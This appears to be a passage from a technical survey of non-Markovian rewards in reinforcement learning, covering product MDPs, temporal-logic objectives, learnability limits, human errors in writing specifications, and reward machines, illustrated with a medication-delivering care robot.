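The automaton starts in "done", and any other reading leaves the node unchanged.

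The product MDP runs this automaton alongside the robot's clock. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an original state and a node. If δ(q, s, a) is the node that the automaton reaches from q after reading the labels of state s and action a, the transition probabilities are

P′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, s, a), and 0 otherwise

So the clock moves as it did before, and the automaton follows along without adding any randomness.

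| Clock | Node | Robot gives a pill | Robot gives no pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | due or done | no visit | 0, then due |
| Morning | due | +1, then done | 0, then due |
| Evening | due | +1, then done | 0, then due |
| Evening | done | −10, then done | 0, then done |

The reward is now Markov because each row gives one reward per action, and nothing else in the history can change it. With any discount factor γ below 1, the best policy gives the pill in the morning, since waiting until evening earns only γ. If something prevents the morning delivery, the robot gives the pill in the evening, which a robot that follows only the clock could not do safely.

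Solving the product also solves the original problem. Every history of the robot matches exactly one path through the product, because the labels determine how the node moves. The history and the path have the same probability and the same rewards. A policy for the product can therefore be used in the original process, with the same expected return, by running the automaton on the history and looking up the action. The product is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. No policy based on the whole history can do better in the original process, because the same choices would then do better in the product too.

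Later work relies on this argument. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves the same result for automata that compute numerical rewards, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses the 2018 construction to make its rewards Markov.

The two-node automaton gives a reward when it moves between nodes, like the reward machines that came into use from 2018. Brafman and colleagues instead give each formula its own automaton and give the reward when that automaton enters an accepting node. The +1 formula then needs at least three nodes, because the automaton needs separate nodes for a first pill given just now and one given earlier in the day, even though both lead to the same rewards from then on.

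### How large the memory gets

A small change to a reward rule can greatly change how much memory it needs. Suppose a nurse can give a pill at any step, and a pill earns a reward only if the nurse gave none in the previous ten steps. The agent has to count the steps since the last pill, up to ten, which takes 11 nodes. Now suppose a blood test earns a reward only if the patient had a pill exactly ten steps ago. The agent has to remember whether the patient had a pill at each of the last ten steps, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes. Thiébaux and colleagues use this second kind of rule, written ⊖ᵏf, to show that even the smallest equivalent MDP can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

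The worst case is even worse for the 2018 method. An LDLf formula is first turned into an automaton that may have several possible next nodes, which can take exponentially many nodes, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. Brafman and colleagues say the result is usually manageable in practice. The worst case for a past formula is smaller, because its truth depends only on which of its subformulas are true, and k subformulas allow at most 2ᵏ combinations.

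The groups also define a minimal translation differently. The second 1996 version aims for the fewest states that give the right reward in every future that some policy could reach. Thiébaux and colleagues found that it can miss this minimum when there are several reward formulas. In their test, each of n formulas gave the same reward if its condition had held one step earlier. The 1996 method tracked which conditions had held, although only the total reward mattered, and the size of its MDP relative to the original grew linearly with n. The MDP from the future-directed method was never more than three times the size of the original.

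That method achieves what Thiébaux and colleagues call blind minimality. It merges two histories if they lead to the same rewards in every conceivable future, including those that cannot happen. Suppose a formula rewards coffee that arrives exactly three steps after a request, in a building where fetching coffee always takes longer. The method will still track each request for three steps, because it can't determine in advance that the coffee won't arrive in time.

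Brafman and colleagues reduce each formula's automaton to its smallest form before building the product. They prove that the combined automaton is then also as small as possible, provided it keeps the accepting nodes of different formulas apart. This makes it easy to add a formula, which requires one more automaton and no changes to the others. But the product can still have unnecessary states, because the proof doesn't consider what can happen in the MDP. Even the two-node pill automaton produces a product with one state too many, since the product contains two versions of midnight that lead to identical futures. Merging them leaves one state in the morning and two in the evening, the same memory that Haskell's method gives.

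The 1997 method has no guarantee about the size of the expanded state space. It adds the same variables to every state and relies on the solver to ignore those that turn out not to matter. In one of Bacchus and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order, but in bad weather the trip is too risky to attempt. Once the solver has established this, it no longer needs to track when the order came in, at least while the weather is bad. The 1996 translation would have to keep that information, because it is done before the best policy is known and has to work for every policy.

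### Which method was fastest

For several years these were comparisons on paper. Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2012), in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, first presented in 2003, built the first system that could run the methods side by side. Thiébaux and colleagues then used it for a longer series of tests on artificial problems. Some of their results, for rewards that involve n conditions with n up to 12, were:

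| What earns the reward | Size of the smallest MDP, relative to the original | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n conditions hold together for the first time | constant | 1997 variables, with a check for reachable states | 1996 minimal version |
| The n conditions occur in order from the start | proportional to n | Future formulas | 1997 variables |
| All n conditions held together n steps ago | proportional to 2ⁿ | 1997 variables | 1996 minimal version |

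The method with added variables was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory, which happened in the last of these tests once n was large enough. Future formulas did best on long sequences of events because they process the events one at a time, while the methods based on past formulas break the sequence into pieces and have to reconstruct the order.

The type of reward and its wording both affected running time much more than how the world behaved. Writing "all n conditions held n steps ago" as n separate statements, one per condition, leaves the reward the same, but it changed the running time of every method. A designer who knows nothing about the solver could easily choose the slower wording.

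Thiébaux and colleagues also tried a more realistic elevator problem, with extra reward for carrying some passengers nonstop and for keeping others with a supervisor. Future formulas were the fastest, but only very small instances were feasible. At a planning competition in 2000, another program had solved a version without non-Markovian rewards, with 20 passengers and 40 floors, in about 1,000 seconds on a much slower computer. Even when the translation is automatic, a planner still has to solve the larger MDP it produces.

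### The person who writes the rule and the agent that reads the labels

All of these methods need someone who can state the rule exactly, including the numbers, which is harder than it looks. For example, the past formulas for the pill rule give the wrong reward for the first pill if the robot's records begin with a morning visit. There has been no midnight yet, so ¬p S n is false and the pill scores −10. The translation would reproduce this mistake.

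A finite automaton can only approximate some preferences, such as those in a habit model, where the stock can take infinitely many values. Other preferences might fit an automaton, but the person may be unable to state the rule. For example, a patient who dislikes how a day went may not know which events, in which order, were responsible.

The agent must also detect every event that the rule mentions. *Do It for HER* (2026), which extends these rewards to a richer logic, treats the labels as features that the agent receives at each step. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes labels as the only way a formula can refer to what happens in the MDP. If the night nurse gives a pill and the robot doesn't detect it, p stays false and the automaton stays in "due". The robot can then earn +1 in the product MDP for a delivery that will harm the patient. The proof that optimal policies carry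 over is still correct, but only for the reward computed from the robot's labels, which no longer matches the reward the patient cares about.

Even a small error rate is costly. Suppose that the robot's camera misses a fraction ε of the pills that the robot itself gives. The robot follows the best policy for the product, so it always gives a pill in the morning. Whenever the camera misses that pill, the robot gives another in the evening. The average score per day is

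1 − 10ε

At ε = 0.1 the average is zero, and the patient would do just as well with a robot that never delivered anything.

Brafman and colleagues left for future work the case where nobody can write the reward rule. They proposed extending inverse reinforcement learning so that an agent could learn non-Markovian rewards from behaviour.

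## Learning to satisfy temporal logic over unending runs, 2014 to 2026

The automata in the last section test the history so far and give a reward when a pattern is complete, but some goals are never complete. A care robot may be required to keep checking on its patient for as long as it runs, or never to enter the medicine store. No finite record of its behavior can show that it will keep checking or that it will stay out of the store.

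Standard linear temporal logic (LTL) describes such unending runs. Besides □ ("always") and ○ ("at the next step"), it has ◇ ("eventually") and a stricter "until" than the one above: f U g now requires g to happen at some point. With n for midnight and p for a pill, the pill rule becomes

□(n → ○(¬n U p)) ∧ □(p → ○(¬p U n))

The first half requires a pill between each midnight and the next. The second half forbids another pill before midnight once the patient has had one.

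In this version, the agent maximises the satisfaction probability, the probability that the whole run makes the formula true. The designer no longer has to choose numbers such as +1 and −10, but one overdose in ten years counts as the same failure as one every day. Suppose each day carries an independent 0.1% risk of a second pill. The chance of avoiding an overdose is 69% over a year, 2.6% over ten years and zero over an unending run. Any policy with a constant daily risk scores zero, however small the risk, so the objective ranks a careful robot no higher than a reckless one.

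### Automata that accept unending runs

A Büchi automaton has some transitions marked as accepting, and it accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. If c is true whenever the robot checks on the patient, the goal □◇c ("always eventually check") needs only one node, with an accepting transition each time c is true. The goals that Büchi automata can express are called ω-regular, and they include every goal that LTL can express.

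A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express all of them. For ◇□d, "eventually the robot docks and stays docked", it would have to detect the start of the final stay, which depends on the future. Researchers have used two other kinds of automaton to get round this:

- A Rabin automaton has pairs of transition sets (B, G). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often.
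- A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton allows a free choice, which becomes an extra action for the agent. For ◇□d, the agent declares at some point that the final stay has begun, and any later departure makes the run fail.

Either automaton can run alongside the MDP in a product MDP, as before. With probability 1, a run of a finite product settles in an end component, a set of states and actions that the agent can stay within forever. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of settling in an end component where the run is accepting. Standard algorithms can compute it from the transition probabilities, but a learning agent does not know those probabilities, and most learning algorithms also need a reward at each step.

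### Turning acceptance into reward

In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at learning to satisfy temporal logic over unending runs. They used a Rabin automaton and, for one pair (G, B) at a time, gave a positive reward for transitions in G and a negative reward for transitions in B. Hahn, Perez and colleagues found two faults in this scheme in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

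One problem with rewarding each accepting transition is that rewards add up, while acceptance depends only on whether accepting transitions keep occurring forever. Suppose one policy always produces an accepting transition every ten steps. Another has a 50% chance of producing one at every step forever and a 50% chance of never producing any. The first policy satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. With a reward of 1 per accepting transition, their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent chooses the worse policy.

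The other fault comes from choosing a Rabin pair in advance. In an example with four rooms in a square, the agent must settle in either of the two rooms next to its starting room and never enter the room diagonally opposite. Moving takes it to a random neighbouring room, so moving once and then staying there always succeeds. But each pair gives a reward for only one of the two good rooms, so an agent that lands in the other moves again and risks entering the forbidden room. When both directions are equally likely, it succeeds only two times in three.

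Hahn and colleagues instead use a limit-deterministic automaton and add a final state to the product. After each accepting transition, the run moves to the final state with probability 1 − ζ, and only the final state carries a reward. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, however rare those transitions are, while a run with only k reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 20, that probability is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 but only 0.02 at ζ = 0.999, so ζ has to be close to 1.

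They prove that above some threshold for ζ, the best policy for reaching the final state is also best for the original goal, but the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. A high ζ also delays the reward, which slows learning. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, reduced the delay with a scheme equivalent to discounting with a biased discount factor.

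### Operators that expire

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, changed the logic instead. They began with a case where ordinary rewards fail. An agent must reach a goal without touching a bad state and has two routes. Route A passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. Route B gets stuck in a bad state forever with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal safely. Route B is better for every p below 1, because route A always fails.

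Now let the goal be worth +1 and each step in a bad state −r, with a discount factor of 0.8. The values of the routes are

A: 0.64 − 0.8r

B: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

Route B has the higher value only if r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.2 or more, no penalty works, because increasing r lowers route B's value at least as much as route A's. The discounted sum counts every step in a bad state, but the person cares only about whether any such step occurred. One bit of memory solves this by limiting the penalty to the first bad step.

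Even with memory, "always" is extremely sensitive to small risks. If an action is certain to keep the agent in a good state, □g has probability 1, but if the action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, the probability is 0. No fixed number of trials can rule out such a small risk.

Littman and colleagues therefore let the operators expire at random. At each step, "always" ends with probability η, and it counts as satisfied if nothing has gone wrong by then. If the action fails with probability ε per step, the satisfaction probability is

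η / (η + (1 − η)ε)

For ε = 0.001, this value is 0.99 if "always" lasts ten steps on average and 0.73 if it lasts 365. The value now changes smoothly with ε, so a good estimate of ε gives a nearly correct answer. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives the expiring operators a formal semantics. The designer has to choose η, which sets how long "always" lasts on average, and someone who really means "never" would not accept any η above zero.

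### Discounted rewards without the transition probabilities

Each of these methods requires someone to set a parameter, whether ζ, a discount factor or an expiry rate. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues asked whether a translation could avoid this requirement. It would take the states, actions, labels and formula, and return a reward whose optimal policies also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. They proved that no such translation exists for discounted rewards, even for a goal as simple as ◇h, "eventually reach h".

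Suppose, for example, that the robot must eventually reach a nurse (◇h) and can either use a phone or wait at a door. The phone connects at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes dead for good. The door opens at each step with probability q > 0, so it opens eventually with probability 1. The door is therefore always better for satisfying ◇h. With a reward of 1 for reaching the nurse and a discount factor of γ, the phone is worth 0.9 and the door is worth q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

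| Discount factor γ | Chance q that the door opens at each step | Value of the door | Choice with the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.92 | Door |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.09 | Phone |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.91 | Door |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | Phone |

A higher γ fixes one case, but the problem returns if the door opens more slowly. The proof extends this to any discounted reward, including one that depends on the entire history. If the phone always connects and the door never opens, the reward must give the phone a higher value by some margin. Now let the door open very rarely and the phone fail very rarely. Discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, so the two values hardly change. The phone's value is still higher, even though only the door now reaches the nurse with probability 1.

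The failure comes from discounting, so a larger memory cannot fix it. It is also unclear whether the formula is closer to what the patient wants. Unlike discounting, the formula ◇h gives no weight to delay, so in the last row of the table the robot would wait 10,000 steps on average to avoid a 10% risk, when many patients would rather use the phone.

Alur and colleagues found that average reward works better. If a two-node machine gives 0 per step until the robot reaches the nurse and 1 per step afterward, its average reward equals the probability that the robot reaches the nurse. A similar machine works for "never". But they proved that for "infinitely often", no machine reading only the labels works in every MDP, because a run can meet the goal so rarely that its average reward is lower than that of a riskier alternative.

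### Which formulas can be learned from finite data

An agent may be unable to learn to satisfy a formula with a useful guarantee, even without translating the formula into a reward. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The agent must find a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends on ε, δ and the size of the MDP, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

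Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula meets this standard only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. "No second pill in the next 30 days" qualifies, but "never a second pill in one day" does not. Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version, which covers "always" and "eventually".

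Suppose that a panel has two buttons. One calls the nurse and the other disables the panel for good, but each press has an effect only with probability p. Until a press has an effect, the robot has no way to tell the buttons apart and can only guess. The chance that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, so any learner that meets the standard needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 presses at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p could be smaller still, no number of samples is enough for every panel.

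Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this problem, varying p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. As p fell, the algorithms needed many more samples to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time. The same was true on a second test problem.

A deadline helps because it makes very rare events almost irrelevant. If the robot has only 100 presses to reach the nurse and p is one in a million, neither button will probably have any effect in time, so guessing wrong makes very little difference. For a care robot with a limited working life, an objective with a deadline still captures most of what the patient wants.

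### Guarantees with extra knowledge, and learning in the limit

Another response is to give the agent some knowledge of its environment. If the robot knows that p is at least 0.001, it knows that pressing one button about 2,300 times gives it at least a 90% chance of seeing an effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) lists PAC results that assume the agent knows the smallest transition probability, the time the MDP takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, or the expected distance to the target. Other algorithms return a policy with an estimate of how far it may be from the best, though that estimate can be too wide to be useful.

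Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, need neither the extra knowledge nor the deadline, but they lose the bound on samples. They first show why average reward needs memory, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that makes the visit and then stays at home forever has the same average reward as one that never leaves, because a single trip doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A reward on single transitions therefore cannot distinguish success from failure. A machine with nodes for no visits, one visit and more than one can distinguish them by giving a reward of 1 for each step in the one-visit node.

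For ω-regular goals in general, their machine reads the transitions themselves and records every one seen so far. It uses this record to compute which sets of states the agent could apparently stay in forever while satisfying the goal. For each set, it fixes one way of doing so and gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent follows that plan. The agent therefore loses no reward when its visits to an accepting transition are rare. If the agent departs from the plan, the reward stops until the agent discovers a new transition. Alur and colleagues' result on "infinitely often" does not apply, because it covers only machines that read labels alone.

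Even the pill example's product MDP, with only eight transitions, allows up to 2⁸ = 256 different records. If someone knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, the machine needs only one more node than the automaton for the formula.

To learn from this reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and allows an error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every successful round returns an optimal policy, but nobody can tell from the data when that round has been reached.

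Palasamudram and colleagues reach a similar guarantee without rewards. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it reduces the allowed error and chance of failure at the same rate. On a panel with p = 0.001, the assumption becomes true at stage 10. Once the allowed error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, a nearly optimal policy must be optimal. They prove this for "eventually" goals, to which other LTL goals reduce. Optimal policies appeared quickly in their tests on standard problems, but the stage at which they appear still depends on quantities that the agent doesn't know.

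Researchers have continued working on narrower cases. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for a class of "infinitely often" goals with one constraint, using a simulator that can sample any state and action. It leaves general ω-regular goals for later work. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) applies a standard learning algorithm to "eventually" goals in MDPs without maximal end components.

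Le and colleagues also assume that the agent fully observes the state, so their guarantees do not cover cases where a night nurse gives pills out of the robot's sight.

### Whether the formula means what the person intended

All these guarantees apply to the formula as written, and people sometimes write the wrong formula. A caregiver might write the first half of the pill rule as □(n → ◇p), "after every midnight, the patient eventually gets a pill". A robot that gives one pill every ten days satisfies this, because a pill eventually follows each midnight. If the caregiver leaves out the □, the formula applies only to the first step of the run.

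Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied such mistakes after a roboticist made an error explaining LTL at a research talk and the audience did not notice. They ran four rounds over two years, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who had already used LTL, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated LTL into English, translated English into LTL, or decided whether a given run satisfied a formula. For example, the formula "Red" is false for a panel whose red light comes on at the second step and stays on, because a formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first step.

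Errors were most common in translating English into LTL, which is what someone specifying a goal has to do. Participants from research groups made errors similar to the students'. The interviews suggested that many of these errors came from misconceptions rather than slips. Most participants came from one university course or from research groups, so the study does not show how patients or caregivers would do.

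Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 participants, including people with no training in logic. The participants read rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a related language with explicit times and numerical measurements. In each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, at least one such plan would lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

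The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules in the full set were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but more than half the time they missed that a rule allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but showing the rules as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

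The task was harder than reading a formula, because participants also had to imagine every plan that the rules allowed. But someone approving a robot's rules has to do the same, and approving a rule that permits harm is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

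People have similar trouble writing formulas. *Right or Wrong* (2024) analysed novices' submissions to exercises in a software-modelling language. The submissions were correct 37% of the time in relational logic and less often in first-order and temporal logic, where the formulas were often too permissive.

Language models can now write the formulas, but some of the same errors remain. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in a set of failed translations. In 32 cases part of the requirement was missing, in 23 the formula could be true when the requirement was violated, and in 18 an expected temporal operator was missing. Only 2 had incorrect syntax, so a syntax checker would have caught very few of them.

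Better tools can help people without training. In a user study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants who had never studied logic used an interface to build temporal queries about an agent's behaviour and watch matching videos. Their success rate was significantly above the study's threshold on every question, although some misunderstood or ignored the constraints. Showing examples could also help with the pill rule, because a caregiver who cannot see what is wrong with □(n → ◇p) would probably object at once to a sample run in which the patient goes nine days without a pill.

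## Reward machines, 2018 to 2026

A caregiver who gets the pill rule wrong in temporal logic might still be able to draw it as two boxes with arrows between them. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines, which use such a diagram directly as the reward function and give the learning algorithm access to it.

### The machine for the pill rule

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩:

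- U is a finite set of nodes, and u₀ is the node where the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal nodes, which end the task. It can be empty.
- δ_u(u, σ) is the next node when the machine is in u and σ is the set of labels true at that step.
- δ_r(u) is an ordinary Markov reward function, r(s, a, s′), which applies while the machine is in u.

In a simple reward machine, δ_r(u, σ) is just a number that depends on the node and the labels. That is enough for the pill rule. With n for midnight and p for a pill, the machine is

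U = {due, done}, u₀ = done, F = ∅

δ_u(due, {p}) = done, δ_u(done, {n}) = due, and otherwise the node stays the same

δ_r(due, {p}) = +1, δ_r(done, {p}) = −10, and otherwise the reward is 0

These are the same two nodes as in the automaton for the pill rule above, and they give the same product MDP. A designer can only attach a fixed number to a formula, because a formula is either true or false, but under the general definition each node can have its own reward function. For example, the caregiver could penalise the robot for each decibel of noise while the machine is in "done" and the patient is resting, but not penalise noise in "due". A machine with a single node can express any Markov reward.

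The machine also shows the learner how the reward works. Most learning algorithms receive only a number for each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody had to program the function that produces that number, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent.

### Learning from steps that did not happen

The simplest way to use a reward machine is to run a standard algorithm on the product MDP. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the value of action a in state s and node u. After a step with reward r to state s′ and node u′, it makes the update

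q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α[r + γ max_{a′} q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

where the learning rate α sets how far each step moves the estimate. This finds an optimal policy in the limit, but it is wasteful, because the agent learns about a node only while the machine is in it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues help the agent learn more from each step with a method they call counterfactual experiences. After every real step, the algorithm works out, for each node, what reward the machine would have given and which node would have come next. It then updates the estimate for every node.

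Suppose that all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The patient has not had a pill today, and the robot gives one in the evening. The next state is midnight, where every estimate is still 0, so the updates are

| Node | Reward | Next node | New estimate for giving a pill in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| due (what happened) | +1 | done | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| done (what would have happened) | −10 | done | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

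The robot has never given anyone a second pill, but it has learned to avoid doing so. It could learn this only because the reward machine already included the −10 penalty for a second pill.

With Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy. The proof requires that the world move from s to s′ with the same probability whichever node the machine is in. If a first pill makes the patient drowsy, and drowsiness changes how the evening visit goes, the imagined step in the table may be wrong unless s records drowsiness. A reward machine can therefore store information that affects only the reward, but anything that also affects what happens next has to be in the agent's state.

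A second method splits the task into smaller ones. For each pair of connected nodes, the agent learns a separate policy, called an option, for moving the reward machine from one to the other, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. The agent often learns quickly this way, but it can settle on a worse policy because each option is trained to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. One coffee machine is 3 steps away and 12 steps from the office, and another is 5 steps away and 6 from the office. The option for fetching coffee goes to the nearer machine, so the trip takes 15 steps instead of the 11 it would take using the other one.

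The structure also supports potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ by treating the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the labels. In their coffee task, this adds 0.09 to each step before the robot has coffee and 0.1 to each step afterwards. It also adds 0.9 or more for breaking a decoration, which ends the task in failure. The agent still gains nothing by breaking one, because it would also earn 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 if it went on collecting 0.09 per step.

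### What the structure is worth in experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods on two grid worlds, a box of moving balls and a simulated running robot. Counterfactual experiences and options beat plain learning on the product in every experiment, and by the most where rewards were rare. Plain Q-learning made almost no progress in a grid world based on Minecraft, with tasks such as collecting wood and iron and then using a factory.

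The running robot, HalfCheetah, has six joints and had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for applying large forces. By the end of training, the agent with counterfactual experiences completed 9 laps on average. The agent with options completed about 6, because it ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot. The base algorithm without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

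On another task, the robot had to run in one direction past a series of markers, with the reward at the last one. It did best with options, reaching the end in under 90 steps. With counterfactual experiences, its results were unreliable, and it took 120 steps in some runs. Imagining a step from a different node helps only if the step would have earned a reward there, which was rarely the case on this task.

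The extra updates make training slower. One office task took 2.5 seconds on the plain product, 11.9 seconds with counterfactual experiences and 16.1 seconds with options. For all ten Minecraft tasks together, the times were 1.3, 49.2 and 62.4 minutes. The extra time is worthwhile if steps in the world must be kept to a minimum, as they must when a patient is involved.

A reward machine can still encode the wrong rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time, but that they do not in general solve the problem of designers leaving something out.

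### Finding the smallest machine that fits the rewards

Often nobody has written the machine down, but the agent can still observe labels and rewards. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, learn the machine and the policy together:

1. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and uses it for Q-learning.
2. If the rewards in some run differ from those the machine predicts, the agent stores that run as a counterexample.
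3. It searches for the smallest machine that gives the right rewards on all stored counterexamples, and then starts learning again with that machine.

If the agent did not have to find the smallest machine, it could memorise its runs by adding a new node for every step. Deciding whether some machine with at most k nodes fits the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all cases. Xu and colleagues write the question as a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a machine with k nodes fits. They run a standard solver on the formula, starting at k = 1 and increasing k by one until the formula is satisfiable. For large problems they recommend faster methods that may miss the smallest machine.

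Suppose the search for a pill robot's reward machine starts with one node. A day with labels n, p (a pill) and then no label has rewards 0, +1, 0, which fit a one-node machine that gives +1 for every pill. A day with labels n, p, p has rewards 0, +1, −10. One node can't give both +1 and −10 for the same label, so the search moves to two nodes. A pill on the following day earns +1 again, so the machine must return to its first node before then.

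The data do not determine exactly when the machine returns to "due". It could do so at midnight, as intended, or at any visit without a pill. With two visits a day, both versions fit every possible log, because the evening visit is the only one between a morning pill and midnight. If the hospital adds a noon visit and the patient takes a pill in the morning but none at noon, an evening pill earns −10 under the intended machine and +1 under the other. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same rewards in a given environment but differ on label sequences that cannot occur there. This does not affect an agent that stays in the same environment, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to reuse the learned machine elsewhere.

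The method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if its runs are long enough. Xu and colleagues tested it on a car that had to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on ordinary roads, and never on priority roads. The car received a reward only if it reached its destination without breaking these rules. The method found optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while two baselines still scored near zero after up to two million. In an office world and a Minecraft world, the baselines had reached only 60% of the optimal reward when the method converged.

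### Asking the environment questions

An agent can also choose its runs to learn about the machine. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: what the automaton does on a given sequence, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. In 2020, Gaon and Brafman, and separately Rens and Raskin, applied this kind of active learning to non-Markovian rewards.

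Such questions are harder to answer by acting in the environment than by asking a teacher. To find out how the machine scores a sequence of labels, the agent has to make that sequence happen, which may take many attempts if its actions have random effects. It has no direct way to check whether the machine it has inferred is correct, and can only keep acting until a reward contradicts it. Some sequences would also be unacceptable to try. A robot that doesn't know the score for a second pill can find out only by giving one, or by reading records of a day when someone else did. The search for the smallest machine has the same problem, because it adds the second node only after an overdose appears in the data.

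### Machines as memory for what the agent cannot see

In 2019, and in a longer article in 2023, Toro Icarte and colleagues also used reward machines as memory for agents that observe only part of the world. The agent looks for a machine whose current node helps it predict its next observation. If a button in one room makes an object appear in another, the node can record whether the agent has pressed the button.

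Like any agent state, a memory may predict observations well but leave out what the person cares about, such as whether the patient has had the pill.

### Scores that vary

The search for a consistent machine breaks down if the rewards are noisy. Suppose a caregiver scores the first pill at 0.9 on one day and 1.1 on the next. Two identical sequences of labels then have different rewards, so no ordinary reward machine fits both. If the sequences differ in some irrelevant way, a machine may fit both, but only with extra nodes to account for the noise.

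*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 paper, lets the machine output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The agent must know a bound ε on how far a reward can be from its mean. A machine fits a run if every observed reward is within ε of the mean the machine gives. When a run doesn't fit, the agent first tries to adjust the means without changing the nodes, and it searches for a new machine only if that fails.

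Corazza and colleagues prove that the method converges to a machine with the correct average rewards, which is enough for an optimal policy. They assume that the range of one noisy reward never completely contains the range of another with a different mean. For example, if one event gives a reward between 0 and 1 and another gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2, the method may not distinguish them.

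The new method learned optimal policies in two tests with noisy rewards, one about mining and one about farming. Xu and colleagues' method ran out of time in both because it kept trying to build larger machines. A simpler fix, which repeats each surprising run and averages the rewards, was slower in the mining test. It got stuck in the farming test because the same run hardly ever happened twice.

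The bound is a strong assumption for scores from people because, unlike a thermometer, they have no stated margin of error. A tired caregiver might enter +10 instead of −10. If the same sequence of labels gets scores more than 2ε apart, again no machine fits. These methods also need a score after every step, but people more often say which of two days they preferred, or just act.

### Who supplies the labels

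Every method so far depends on labels, so someone has to decide which events to label and build a detector for each. Toro Icarte and colleagues list learning the labels and coping with faulty detectors as open problems. They write that if a detector is known to fail sometimes, it is unclear which node the machine should move to.

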